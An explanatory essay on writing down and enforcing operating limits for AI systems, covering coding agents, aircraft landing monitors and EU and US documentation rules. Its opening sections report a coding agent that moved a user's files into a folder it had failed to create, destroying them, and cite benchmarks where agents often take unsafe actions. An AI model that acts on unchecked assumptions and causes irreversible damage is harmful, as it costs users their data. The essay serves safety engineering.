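An assume-guarantee contract applies the same idea to a whole component. The component guarantees a result on the assumption that certain conditions hold. If the assumption is false, the contract guarantees nothing, and even a component that destroys every file has not broken it. A contract is therefore useful only if someone is responsible for checking the assumption. Components fit together when the guarantee of one satisfies the assumption of the next. For example, creating a folder guarantees that the folder exists, and moving files into it assumes that it does. In Gupta's case, the command to create the folder failed, but the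 agent proceeded to the move as though the folder existed.

The request "move these files into a new folder" needs roughly these conditions:

| When | What must be true | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Before creating the folder | The old folder exists and the agent may change it | List it, and save the names and sizes of the files |
| | The new folder will sit where the agent may write | Compare its address with the permitted area |
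| | Nothing there already has that name | Look up the name |
| Before moving anything | The new folder exists and is a folder | List it and expect it to be empty |
| | No two files will end up with the same name | Compare the names on the saved list |
| | Somebody can undo the move | Find a recent backup, or make a copy |
| Afterwards | Every file on the saved list is in the new folder, at the same size | Compare the two lists |

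Gupta's agent would have stopped at the fourth row with every file still in place. It might have stopped at the second, since its own commands placed the new folder outside the project folder. One commenter thought Gupta's instruction was itself the mistake, because users are supposed to let such tools change only what is inside the project folder.

The checks on the list are simple, and an experienced programmer moving a few files by hand would skip most of them, because watching the files appear in a window gives much of the same information. The agent has no such window, so it needs to run the checks.

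Another program could remove the folder between the check and the move, which matters little on one person's laptop but a good deal in a database with many users. It is therefore better to use a command that itself refuses to move files when the folder is missing. In an example from the Hacker News discussion, if the folder is missing and the destination's address ends in a backslash, Windows reports that it cannot find the path and moves nothing. A model will not always remember the backslash, however. The developer of the harness can keep the model from skipping the checks by replacing the general move command with a narrower one that runs the first six checks, moves the files only if they pass, and then runs the seventh.

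### What the tests measure

Most experiments on agent safety have tested more than whether an agent checks its assumptions. Agent-SafetyBench, which researchers at Tsinghua University released at the end of 2024, tests agents on 2,000 cases in 349 simulated environments. The failures it covers include calling a tool before gathering the necessary information and trusting a tool's output without validating it. None of the 16 agents tested scored above 60% for safety. They averaged 68.4% on cases about harmful content and 30.4% on cases about behaviour, so they were much better at withholding dangerous text than at avoiding dangerous actions.

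The cases are hazardous by design, so 30.4% does not mean that an agent goes wrong in seven out of ten ordinary tasks. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and later ones may do much better. The gap between the two scores is the more durable finding, but it covers many kinds of unsafe action, not just those caused by unchecked assumptions.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts* attaches explicit rules to an agent. Each contract specifies that the rules hold with probability at least *p* over a window of *k* steps, with a stated statistical confidence. In the experiments, agents with contracts detected 5.2 to 6.8 minor violations per session that agents without contracts missed. The agents without contracts could hardly have detected these violations, since they had no rules to compare their behavior against. The more useful finding is that several small breaches per session pass unnoticed in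 ordinary use, though the count does not measure how many would have led to harm.

A simple, more direct test could make one folder creation in ten fail silently and record how often the agent checks that the folder exists before moving files into it. This would give a single percentage for each agent, and developers could repeat the test for deletions, database changes and messages to customers.

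Enforcing rules from outside the model has worked better than the models' own scores would suggest. AgentSpec, a small language for writing rules that a separate program applies to an agent's commands, prevented unsafe actions in over 90% of cases with coding agents. Agent-C, which enforces rules about the order of actions, achieved perfect compliance in tests set in a shop and an airline. Both systems need someone to write the rules first, and a rule set that omits "the destination must exist" would not have prevented the loss of Gupta's files.

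### A contract in three layers

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose a chain of contracts for agents, with three separately certified layers. They argue that a single filter on the model's input and output has to decide before most of the relevant information exists. Some facts are available before the agent looks at the world, some only after it has looked, and others only while it is acting.

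In their example, a caregiver tells a care-home robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, bring water if needed and not disturb residents who are resting. The last column applies the same layers to Gupta's request.

| Layer | What it decides | Care robot | Moving Gupta's files |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Whether the plan fits the request, the rules and the user's authority | Rejects a plan that enters rooms during rest hours | Asks whether the agent may write outside the project folder |
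| Operational | Whether the present state of the world is one in which the agent may act, and how freely | Blocks Room 15 because of a clinical procedure, and limits speed in a dim corridor | Finds that the new folder does not exist and blocks the move |
| Functional | Whether each action stays safe while it happens | Keeps the robot's movements within safe bounds | Stops after the first file if it has not arrived |

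Each layer's guarantee serves as the next layer's assumption. The operational layer contains an operational design domain like those for cars, extended to cover authorisation and privacy. It also sets an "autonomy envelope", which consists of the agent's level of autonomy, the tools it may use and the number of steps it may take before the next checkpoint. A coding agent, for example, could be allowed many steps when running commands that only read files, but just one when running commands that delete them.

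The layers' probabilities combine by the chain rule. If U, O and F stand for the three layers doing their jobs,

P(all three) = P(U) × P(O given U) × P(F given U and O)

The two conditional probabilities are hard to measure, but even without them there is a floor:

P(all three) ≥ P(U) + P(O) + P(F) − 2

If each layer is 99% reliable, the system is safe at least 97% of the time, which still allows up to 30 unsafe runs in a thousand. If each is 90% reliable, the minimum falls to 70%. At 60%, the calculated minimum is −20%, which provides no guarantee. The calculation is therefore most useful when each layer is already very reliable.

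The proposal's best feature is that it makes a separate layer responsible for the missing check. In Gupta's case the model planned the move, ran it and judged the result. Under the proposal, the operational layer would have made the judgment about the folder. But that layer relies on an estimate of the world's state. If the estimate comes from the model's own text, the layer won't catch the false belief about the folder. Tesla's visibility monitor has a similar weakness, because it depends on the camera it is supposed to check. Bensalem and colleagues make the verdict deterministic, so that the same estimate always gives the same yes or no, and leave uncertainty about the estimate to an earlier stage. That makes the verdict easy to audit, but no more accurate than the estimate. A coding agent's harness would therefore have to read the disk afresh rather than rely on the model's text.

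Their claim that three layers are "structurally required" is weaker than it looks, because they allow that a single component could do all the checking if it reconstructs the three stages inside itself. One program that runs before the plan and before and after each command would then count as three layers, and hardly any sensible design could be a counterexample. Their advice to check each condition once the facts about it are available is still sound. The order is also less tidy for software than for a robot. A command can change the disk, so the second check has to run again before each step, which their checkpoints would permit.

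The proposal is a position paper that sketches a system but does not build one. It presents the benchmark scores as consistent with its argument, not as proof. Its open problems include estimating the probabilities from an agent's records, where each step depends on the last, and keeping the contracts valid when conditions drift. Nobody can calculate the floor above for a real agent until the first problem is solved.

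### Can a general-purpose system have an envelope?

An operational layer needs a domain to compare the world with. A robotaxi company can list road types and weather, but a coding agent can work on a school timetable in the morning and a payroll system in the afternoon. Khlaaf argued that without a defined operational envelope, the risks of general models are intractable to evaluate because the models have too many applications, each with its own risks. The number of possible action sequences also grows quickly, and an agent with 30 commands can combine them in about 590 trillion ways over ten steps.

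Khlaaf proposes defining the envelope for a chosen application. Developers and auditors would describe the conditions in which the system is meant to work, then look for hazards within them. A question such as "May this agent issue refunds of up to £50 to customers whose orders the shop's database shows as late?" can then have an answer, even if "Is this model safe?" does not. Agent-C's perfect scores on shop and airline tasks fit this view, since a refund policy is short enough to write out.

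Khlaaf also separates safety from doing what the user intended. A system that meets its specification can still cause harm, so "whatever the user asks" is not an adequate definition of an agent's envelope. For example, an agent told to free up space on a shared disk could do so by deleting a colleague's only copy of a report.

One difficulty with this reply is deciding who writes the envelope. A bank that installs an agent can hire people to do it, but users like Gupta, who was trying a new tool for an evening or so, will not write contracts. Most of the work therefore falls to the company that makes the product. It cannot foresee every task, but it knows that its product edits files in a folder and runs commands on a particular operating system, and it can set limits at that level. According to one commenter, Claude Code asks whether the user trusts a folder before starting there, while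 Gemini CLI would open in the root directory, which contains everything on the disk, without asking.

Showing that a system works in its stated conditions is harder than writing those conditions down. If 299 test runs in a row succeed, and the tests resemble real use, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. A shop that handles thousands of refunds can run that many tests, but someone who wants to reorganise one folder once cannot. Much of the appeal of a general agent is that it can take on jobs nobody has done before. For these jobs, a per-use envelope states operating conditions as an operational design domain (ODD) does, but without the testing to support them.

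The damage from a one-off job can still be limited. Vanlightly suggests asking whether anyone can undo each potentially destructive action, and borrowing methods from databases, such as keeping old versions, logging every operation before applying it and storing backups that the agent can only read. One Hacker News commenter had told Claude to save a version after every command. Claude deleted a file by mistake and then ran what the commenter considered the wrong command to restore it, but the file still came back because the last saved version was only one step old. Isolation alone would not have protected Gupta's files, which were inside the folder that the agent had permission to change.

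Limits of this kind can be written without predicting the agent's task. For example, a program can check the explicit rule "Delete only files that have a backup from the last hour" in a payroll system as easily as in a school timetable. The rule protects files much better than it protects anything outside the computer. An agent that sends a customer the wrong email cannot take it back, so someone still has to list the conditions that must hold before the agent sends messages, makes payments or places orders.

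## Camera-guided aircraft landing with its limits written down

An aircraft's final approach is nearly the same every time, whereas a coding agent can be given almost any task. The aircraft descends along a narrow path, and its instruments measure where it is on that path. European regulators also expect engineers to state the conditions of use before anyone flies. If engineers can write down and check a neural network's operating boundary for any task, they should be able to do it for landing.

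A camera could help guide a landing when an airport has no radio landing equipment or someone is jamming satellite signals. Software finds the runway in the image and calculates the aircraft's position from where the runway appears. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, by researchers mostly based in Toulouse, covers the first step. They trained a small neural network to draw a box around the runway, wrote down the network's limits, and tested three kinds of monitor on it.

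### From the approach path to the picture

The Toulouse team defined the operational design domain (ODD) at the level of the aircraft, following earlier work by Cappi and colleagues. It has four conditions:

- The runway has distinctive markings, such as a centre line and the row of stripes at its end.
- The aircraft is inside the approach cone of exactly one runway.
- The camera sees the whole runway.
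- The approach takes place in clear daylight, without fog, rain or other bad weather.

Six numbers define the cone.

| Parameter | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the approach | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (about 150 m to 5.6 km) |
| Vertical angle of the path | 2.2° to 3.8° |
| Sideways angle from the centre line | 4° either way |
| Roll | 10° either way |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Yaw | 10° either way |

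Three nautical miles out, an aircraft is inside the cone if it is roughly 210 to 370 metres up and within 390 metres of the centre line. At the near end, it has to be 6 to 10 metres up and within about 10 metres of the centre line. A computer can check whether the aircraft is within these limits using satellite positioning and motion sensors.

The network receives only the picture, so someone has to translate these limits into properties of images. Suppose the camera's picture is 2,000 pixels wide and covers 60°. A runway 45 metres wide is then about 14 pixels across at 3 nautical miles and over 500 at the shortest distance allowed. For runways of that width, the distance limit therefore also limits how small the runway may appear. A 30-metre runway at 3 nautical miles is 9 pixels across, as small as a 45-metre one at 4.5 nautical miles, but it can still meet all four conditions because none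 of them includes runway width.

The training pictures did not match the written limits either. The team started with 12,212 synthetic Google Earth images from a collection made for this task. Only 7,868 (64%) lay inside the cone, and the team discarded the rest. It trained the network on 6,410 pictures of 22 runways and tuned it on 1,458 pictures of five others. Keeping the runways separate matters because pictures of one runway are so alike that a network could do well by memorising it. For the same reason, the training pictures amount to a sample of only 22 runways.

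### What EASA asks for and what it leaves open

EASA, the European aviation regulator, also wants developers to work from the aircraft down to the model. They begin with a concept of operations, which describes how people will use the system, then define the two domains introduced in the opening section, one for the whole system and one for the machine-learned component. According to *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (2025), these definitions are central to what EASA calls learning assurance. Learning assurance is the counterpart to the development rules for ordinary software and covers the data and training as well as the finished model.

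In September 2026, EASA summarised its approach for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific (EASA, 2026). It asks for evidence that a system performs safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". It suggests that authorities ask applicants what the boundaries of that domain are, what the system should not be used for, whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge cases, and how the operator will notice if performance declines in service.

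EASA's latest finished guidance is Issue 2 of its concept paper, from March 2024. It covers Level 1 systems, which assist a person, and Level 2 systems, which act under a person's oversight. A runway detector that only shows the pilot a position would be Level 1, and one that helps to steer would be Level 2. On 3 June 2026 EASA published Proposed Issue 03 for comment until 12 August. According to EASA's notice, the draft adds Level 3, in which the human user may be remote or absent, and further techniques such as reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error. As part of its separate rulemaking, EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in November 2025, and Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the agency is moving toward requirements for particular domains of aviation.

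Developers still have to do much of the work themselves. Open questions remain about how to specify the two domains, so *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes processes and notation for doing it. Aviation engineers set an upper limit on how often a dangerous event may happen, but *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) found that the guidance does not explain how to derive a model's required accuracy from that limit.

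Pai works through the problem for a camera that spots No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis. The safety analysis allows the machine-learned part 2 failures in 10,000 flights. The software examines 12 successive pictures and confirms a sign if it detects one in enough of them. The example assumes that the network misses the sign in 20% of pictures and that the misses are independent. If the software needs six detections out of 12, it misses about one sign in 250, which is far above the limit. If it needs only four, it misses about one in 16,000, which is well within the limit, but the crew will get more false alerts.

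The calculation depends heavily on the misses being independent. With Pai's figures for taxiing speed, braking and the pilot's reaction time, the camera has to take the 12 pictures within about 1.2 seconds, so glare that spoils one probably spoils them all. If the system always missed a sign in either all 12 pictures or none, it would miss one sign in five whatever the rule. A developer therefore needs to know which conditions cause the misses, and how long those conditions last, before setting an accuracy requirement.

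How often each condition occurs also matters. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates this with a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs reports an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses the opposite mix reports 86%. At the actual ratio of cats to dogs in Germany, the accuracy is 90.7%. Wiesbrock proposes attaching probabilities to the expert's list of conditions, including how one condition changes the odds of another.

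### Three kinds of runtime monitor

The Toulouse team sorts monitors by what they examine: the operating conditions, the input, or the model at work.

An ODD monitor checks measurements against the listed conditions before the network runs. Its rules are usually simple enough for engineers to verify and certify. It catches any breach of a listed limit that a sensor can measure, but misses unmeasured breaches and failures within the limits. In the experiment, the monitor checked only position, because the image collection had no weather data for checking the "clear daylight" condition.

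An out-of-distribution monitor compares the input with the training data. The team's version measures the brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and amount of sharp edges in every training picture, then learns the usual range of each property, leaving out the most extreme values, for example 1%. In operation it rejects any picture with a property outside its range. It can catch noise or blur that nobody thought to list, but it misses strange content when all four properties are within range, so a lorry parked on the runway would probably pass. Detecting unfamiliar content takes a more complex monitor that can interpret the scene.

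An out-of-model-scope monitor looks for signs that the network is making a mistake, so it can run only after the network has processed the picture. For each correct detection in training, the team recorded the values in the network's last layer and stored the ranges into which groups of them fell. The monitor flags any detection whose values lie outside all the stored ranges. Many published out-of-distribution detectors also use internal values like these, but the team classes them as out-of-model-scope monitors because an odd internal value can come from an unfamiliar picture or from a misreading of a familiar one.

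The team also lists other model checks that it did not test:

- A confidence threshold is the simplest, but it lets through confident mistakes, which the section on police face search explains.
- Several networks can vote on the same picture. This exposes cases where they disagree and misses errors that they share.
- A consistency check flags a box that jumps about or vanishes between pictures. It would miss a network that mistook the same road for the runway all the way down.

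### Inside the limits but unlike the training data

An aircraft could be one nautical mile out on a clear afternoon, wings level, on a 3° path to a well-marked runway, with its camera out of focus. All four written conditions would hold, so even an ODD monitor that could check every one of them would accept the picture. But the network has trained only on sharp pictures, so this input would be out of distribution even though it is inside the listed limits.

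Conversely, an aircraft 3.2 nautical miles out on the same afternoon is outside the cone, but its picture has ordinary brightness, colour and edges, and the runway is only slightly smaller than in some training pictures. If the team had kept the 36% of the collection that lay outside the cone, the network would have trained on many pictures like this one.

A picture can also meet both conditions and still mislead the network. An attacker may have altered it in ways people cannot see, for instance, but often nobody can find the cause.

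### How well the monitors worked

The team tested the network on 2,212 synthetic pictures of 79 runways that were not in its training data. They counted a predicted box as correct only if its overlap with the true box was at least 70% of the total area the two boxes covered. A box of the right size fails this test if it is off to one side by more than about 18% of its width. By this standard, the network made an error in 20.2% of the pictures.

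The table gives percentages of all test pictures, except in the last column, which gives the error rate on the pictures the monitors accepted (called "risk" in the eye-screening section).

| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors let through | Correct results refused | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Position check | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6% |
| Picture check | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9% |
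| Model check | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1% |
| Position and model checks | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7% |

According to the paper, the three checks together removed about half of the errors, and their gains nearly add up, so the checks complement each other. But together they also refused 41% of the pictures. Refusing that many at random would have removed 41% of the errors, compared with the 48% that the checks removed. Adding the picture check to the other two refused another 13% of the pictures without lowering the risk.

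The network was wrong on 22% of the pictures that the position check refused and on just under 20% of those it accepted. That gap is small enough to be chance, so there is little sign that the network gets worse at the edge of the cone. The limit may still be worth enforcing, since an aircraft outside the cone perhaps should not be landing. Pictures that passed both the position check and the picture check had a risk of 19.5%, so being inside the listed limits and similar to the training data gave hardly any assurance of a correct result.

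The picture check refused 19% of these ordinary pictures. If it excluded 1% of the training pictures at each end of the four ranges, it should have refused at most 8% of similar pictures. The most likely explanation is that 22 runways were too few to represent 79 others.

In a second experiment, the team degraded the same pictures in five ways at three strengths and left the position data unchanged, so the position check could not detect the damage. Some of the results are below, again as percentages of all pictures.

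| Change to the picture | Network wrong | Refused by picture check | Errors let through by picture check | Errors let through by model check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus, mild | 24.6 | 34.0 | 17.3 | 19.2 |
| Defocus, medium | 42.1 | 100 | 0 | 32.7 |
| Fog, strong | 29.3 | 94.7 | 1.2 | 21.3 |
| Frosted-glass blur, medium | 38.6 | 19.4 | 32.7 | 32.6 |
| Noise, strong | 81.6 | 100 | 0 | 76.9 |

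Here the picture check worked much better than the model check. It rejected every picture with medium defocus or strong noise. The model check missed almost all the errors that strong noise caused. This may be because it examines the boxes that the network draws, and the network draws no box when it finds no runway.

The picture check also rejected nearly all the pictures with strong fog, although the network still read about 71% of them correctly. Those rejections were right under the written limits, which exclude fog. With medium frosted-glass blur, however, the check rejected 19.4% of the pictures, almost the same share as when they were clean. The network's errors had nearly doubled, but the four properties had apparently hardly changed. A developer finds this kind of gap only by testing a monitor against many kinds of damage.

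The researchers conclude that monitors which reject this many correct results are not ready for safety-critical use. Their network was small and their checks deliberately simple, so a larger network and more sophisticated checks should do better. A 20% error rate also makes monitoring harder, because the errors occur throughout the domain and a boundary can only remove those outside it.

A refusal needs a safe response as well. A crew can usually abandon a landing and climb away, but at 140 knots an aircraft covers the 3 nautical miles in about 75 seconds, and a refusal at the near end of the cone comes only two seconds from the runway. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, whose methods inspired the picture check, includes a demonstration of a safe response. An aircraft broke off its landing at a vertiport, a landing site for small aircraft,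 because there were puppets standing in for people on the ground.

### Deriving the limits from recorded conditions

Engineers in the car industry usually develop an ODD from scenarios. In aviation, *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) proposed starting from the data. Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center have since turned recorded conditions directly into a boundary, using the idea of combined similarity described in the opening section. Their method has six steps:

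1. Sort the records into conditions that belong inside the ODD and, if there are any, conditions known to lie outside it. Set aside some of the inside records for the last step.
2. Merge inside records that are too close together for the sensors to tell apart, so that hours of steady flight do not count thousands of times.
3. Give each remaining record a similarity score that is 1 at the record itself and falls with distance. Records in crowded regions get a wide reach and isolated ones a narrow reach.
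4. For any new condition, combine its similarities *s* to all the records: 1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)…(1 − *sₙ*).
5. If a condition known to lie outside scores too high, shrink the reach of the record that contributes most, and repeat until it doesn't.
6. Choose the threshold for membership so that it wrongly excludes only a chosen share of the records set aside, such as 10%.

At a distance of one reach, the similarity to a single record is 0.61. Two records at that distance combine to 1 − 0.39 × 0.39, or about 0.85. In one test the method set the threshold at 0.9923, which a condition would need six such records to meet.

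That test concerned software that helps aircraft avoid each other in flight, with separate parts for vertical and horizontal manoeuvres. Engineers had already specified the correct limits, so Christensen and colleagues could check the method's answers against them. They built the boundaries from 622,110 recorded states for the vertical part and 385,925 for the horizontal one, then tried a million new conditions on each, half random and half close to a recorded state. Over 99% of the conditions the method admitted were valid. But it admitted only 59% of the valid conditions for the vertical part and 46% for the horizontal one, because the recorded flights did not cover large parts of the permitted range. The 10% in step 6 therefore applies only to conditions that arise in the same way as the records, not to all valid conditions.

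The method is good at finding gaps in the data. The researchers removed one region from the vertical data and checked whether the boundary still included it. A convex hull, which encloses the records like an elastic band, wrongly included 55% of the points in that region. The new method included 4%, and only 0.6% when it was given the region's records as examples of what lies outside the boundary.

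The method does less well with many variables and few records. In an artificial test with five variables, one fewer than the landing cone has, the derived region overlapped the true one by at most 3% at the recommended setting with a fixed threshold, and by up to 59% at another setting.

### Should experts or data draw the boundary?

An expert's list gives each parameter its own range, so the landing cone permits a 10° roll combined with a 10° yaw 150 metres from the runway. Records of real landings would contain hardly any such moments, so a boundary drawn from them would exclude the combination. The expert would probably agree to exclude it if asked, but six parameters have 15 pairs and 20 triples to consider, and some of the dependencies are less obvious than this one.

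Records establish only that a condition occurred. If crews often land with a low sun in the camera, the records would put low sun inside the boundary even if the network performs badly in it. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that unsafe conditions are included if they appear in the data, and valid ones are excluded if they don't. A developer could instead mark each record by whether the network got it right and place the failures outside the boundary. This would work if failures clustered in one region, but with errors spread as widely as the runway detector's, the method would have to exclude many small regions throughout the domain. Christensen and colleagues have also not tested how mislabelled records affect the boundary.

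Experts can reason about conditions that nobody has recorded. An engineer may know that a runway's compass direction affects a camera only through the sun's position, and so include airports that no test flight has visited. This saves years of flying, but it can also put a false assumption on the list of operating conditions. The data-derived boundary takes the more cautious approach of excluding such airports until someone flies there, but their exclusion isn't evidence that they are dangerous.

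Christensen and colleagues present their method as a supplement to expert lists, and its best use seems to be comparing its boundary with the expert's. If the expert permits conditions that don't appear in the records, those conditions are untested, and the developer should collect data on them or tighten the limit. If the records include conditions outside the expert's list, either the limit is too tight or crews are breaking it.

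### A helicopter's weight, marked valid or invalid

Helicopters have no sensor that measures their weight in flight, so crews rely on a pessimistic sum of the empty weight, crew, fuel and load. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network from Airbus Helicopters that estimates the weight at take-off. A more accurate estimate could improve terrain warnings and help mechanics decide when to replace parts.

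The network takes 14 flight parameters, including speed, altitude and engine power, each sampled 25 times at half-second intervals. Each parameter has a lower and an upper bound, and these bounds make up the operational design domain (ODD). A set of rules checks the readings against the bounds and labels the result "validity=True" or "validity=False". The bounds can be narrower than the sensors' range, because the engineers may exclude areas where they have too little data or where the network performs badly. The bounds can therefore reflect what the developers have tested as well as how the helicopter flies.

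The engineers required an average error below 3% of the maximum take-off weight and measured 1.9%, or 190 kg for a ten-tonne helicopter. To check that the result was not due to chance, they resampled the 2,110 test errors 10,000 times and found with 99% confidence that the average error is below 2% for take-offs like those in the test set. They also tested the input handling with values at and beyond the edges of the ranges.

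"Valid" means only that the readings are within bounds, so the weight can still be wrong. A speed sensor stuck at a plausible value would pass the rules, and so might readings that are each normal but never occur together, unless a rule covers the combination. The design includes a separate out-of-distribution detector that might catch such cases, but the engineers have not yet combined it with the estimator. The detector would use unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in data without labelled answers, and the draft industry standard the engineers follow does not cover that yet.

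The system that receives an invalid result determines what happens next. The obvious fallback is the pessimistic weight that crews use today, which is somewhat less efficient but safe. Refusing to give a result therefore has much milder consequences here than in a landing aid, so the engineers can set the bounds tightly.

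## Laws that require developers to list limits

Aviation engineers in Europe write down their systems' limits because they need a regulator's approval. Most other AI developers have not had to do this, and two laws were meant to require it. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to describe how well each system works and what may make it work worse, but lawmakers have postponed this requirement to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Since the start of 2025, a US federal rule called HTI-1 has required developers of some predictive clinical software to disclose 31 facts about each tool. Officials have repealed that requirement, and the repeal takes effect on 28 December 2026.

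### What the EU requires in writing

The AI Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, from deployers, who use it in their work. A provider of a high-risk system has to write instructions for use, which go to the deployer, and technical documentation for national authorities and notified bodies, the independent organisations that assess products before sale.

The table matches the minimum contents of the instructions, taken from the European Commission's *Article 13* page, with the four kinds of boundary.

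| What the instructions must contain | Kind of boundary it can record |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Environmental conditions, since the Act defines purpose to include "the specific context and conditions of use" |
| Tested accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect them | Any kind, if the provider knows of it |
| Known or foreseeable circumstances that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, including foreseeable misuse | Any kind, if crossing it could do such harm |
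| Performance for particular groups of people, "when appropriate" | None directly, but it can reveal groups for whom the system works badly |
| Specifications for input data, "when appropriate" | Sensor visibility, such as the least sharpness a picture needs |
| Information for explaining and interpreting the output, "where applicable" | Confidence threshold, by implication |
| Hardware, expected lifetime, maintenance and updates | State assumptions about the system itself, such as "this software is current" |
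| Changes the provider planned in advance | State assumptions about which version is running |
| Human oversight measures | None, but they can include what a person does when a limit is crossed |
| Contact details, and how to collect and read the logs | None |

Environmental conditions are covered best. Sensor visibility is covered too, but the provider makes the first judgment about whether a specification is "appropriate".

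The confidence threshold, the score above which a system's output is shown or acted on, is only implied in Article 13 and in Annex IV, which lists the contents of the technical documentation. The "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" in the Act's article on risk management are pass marks that providers must test against, such as finding 95% of the people in a database. A provider of face search software could hardly give an honest accuracy figure without the match threshold behind it, so a careful one would include both. But Annex IV has no separate entry for who may change the threshold afterwards.

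The rules for the instructions barely cover state assumptions about the world. A provider has to mention one only if it counts as a known or foreseeable circumstance that affects accuracy or creates a risk. The technical documentation must cover more. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, it must describe the key design choices, "including the rationale and assumptions made". It must also describe where the training data came from and how people labelled it. Another article requires providers to formulate their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. That requirement would be relevant to a case like the sepsis model, whose inputs partly reflected what doctors suspected. Annex IV also requires providers to explain why their performance metrics suit the system, so a provider would have to justify an accuracy figure that included scores from after the diagnosis.

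These are some of the most useful entries in either list, but the hospital that buys the software does not receive them, because the technical documentation is for the authorities. Neither list covers which facts must be true when the system is used, or how recently somebody must have confirmed them. For example, neither document has an obvious place to record that a coding agent assumes a folder exists.

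The instructions must be "concise, complete, correct and clear", but a provider will find it hard to be both concise and complete about a system with ten interacting conditions. A provider also can't list a limit that nobody has noticed, and Article 13 doesn't require listed limits to be measurable. For example, "Accuracy may be lower in poor light" names a foreseeable circumstance but answers only the first of the five questions in the opening section, because a deployer can't tell from it what light level is too low.

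### Who is covered, and from when

The high-risk duties should have begun to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved them back a few days before that, because the technical standards were late and some countries had not yet set up the authorities to supervise them. The current dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include identifying people remotely by their faces.
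- 2 August 2028 for AI that is a safety component of a product covered by the EU product laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device, or is itself such a product.

Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption applies to a type and model, so a company that sells one unit in November 2027 can go on selling identical units for years without writing the instructions that Article 13 requires. A deployer that wants a documented system may have to ask for one. The exemption also gives providers a reason to put off a significant redesign, even one that would make the system safer, because the redesign would bring in all the duties at once. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed.

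Cars and aircraft are in a separate part of Annex I of the EU AI Act, and Article 13 does not apply to them directly. For aviation, the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes the sector's own rules. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where other product laws already protect people as well as the Act does, and it can limit duties such as Article 13 for those products. Small and medium-sized companies may supply the technical documentation on a simplified form.

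A general-purpose system becomes high-risk when a person or company gives it a high-risk purpose, and they then take on the provider's duties. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires the original provider to tell the new one about "known limitations and failure modes". This would help a company that built a recruitment tool on another company's language model. But the duty doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be made high-risk. A sentence in the terms of use may be enough, and the new provider would then have to find the model's limits itself.

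### The 31 attributes of a clinical prediction tool

The American rule, HTI-1, covers a much narrower market. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, finalised it in late 2023. ONC certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals and doctors without certified products can lose some of their payments from Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. HTI-1's disclosure duty applies to predictive tools that a developer supplies as part of certified software, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls this duty the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records.

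HTI-1 calls the 31 facts "source attributes" and sorts them into nine groups. Six attributes state operating limits directly:

- the intended use
- the intended patients
- the intended users
- the part the tool should play in a decision
- tasks, situations or populations for which the developer advises against it
- known risks, unsuitable settings and other known limitations

A reader can infer a limit from two more items, the criteria for including patients in the training data and the relevance of that data to the setting where the tool will run. Most of the others are evidence about the tool, such as its accuracy on patients from other hospitals, how the developer checked it for unfairness, and how often it is updated. A few, such as the tool's funding source, only identify it.

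All six are mainly environmental conditions, if patients and staff count as part of a tool's surroundings. No attribute specifically covers missing or poor-quality inputs, which are the equivalent of poor sensor visibility for a program that reads records. A developer had to explain what the output value means, but no attribute covers the score at which staff should act.

HTI-1 would have exposed only part of the sepsis model's problem. The attributes on input variables concern characteristics such as race, sex and age, so a developer could complete them without mentioning antibiotics. The accuracy attributes don't require a cut-off time either, so the developer could have reported a figure that counted scores up to discharge. A developer with no external validation could say that the information was not available, which would still be useful because a hospital could ask why.

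### The repeal

ONC proposed to remove all the source attributes in December 2025, in a rule called HTI-5 that would have cut or revised 41 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. The proposal received more than 6,400 comments, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*.

The final version, which ONC published in October 2026, is much milder than the proposal in most respects, removing 14 criteria instead of 34. But it keeps the proposed cuts to AI requirements. Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that the rule removes every source attribute and a requirement that developers manage the risks of their predictive tools.

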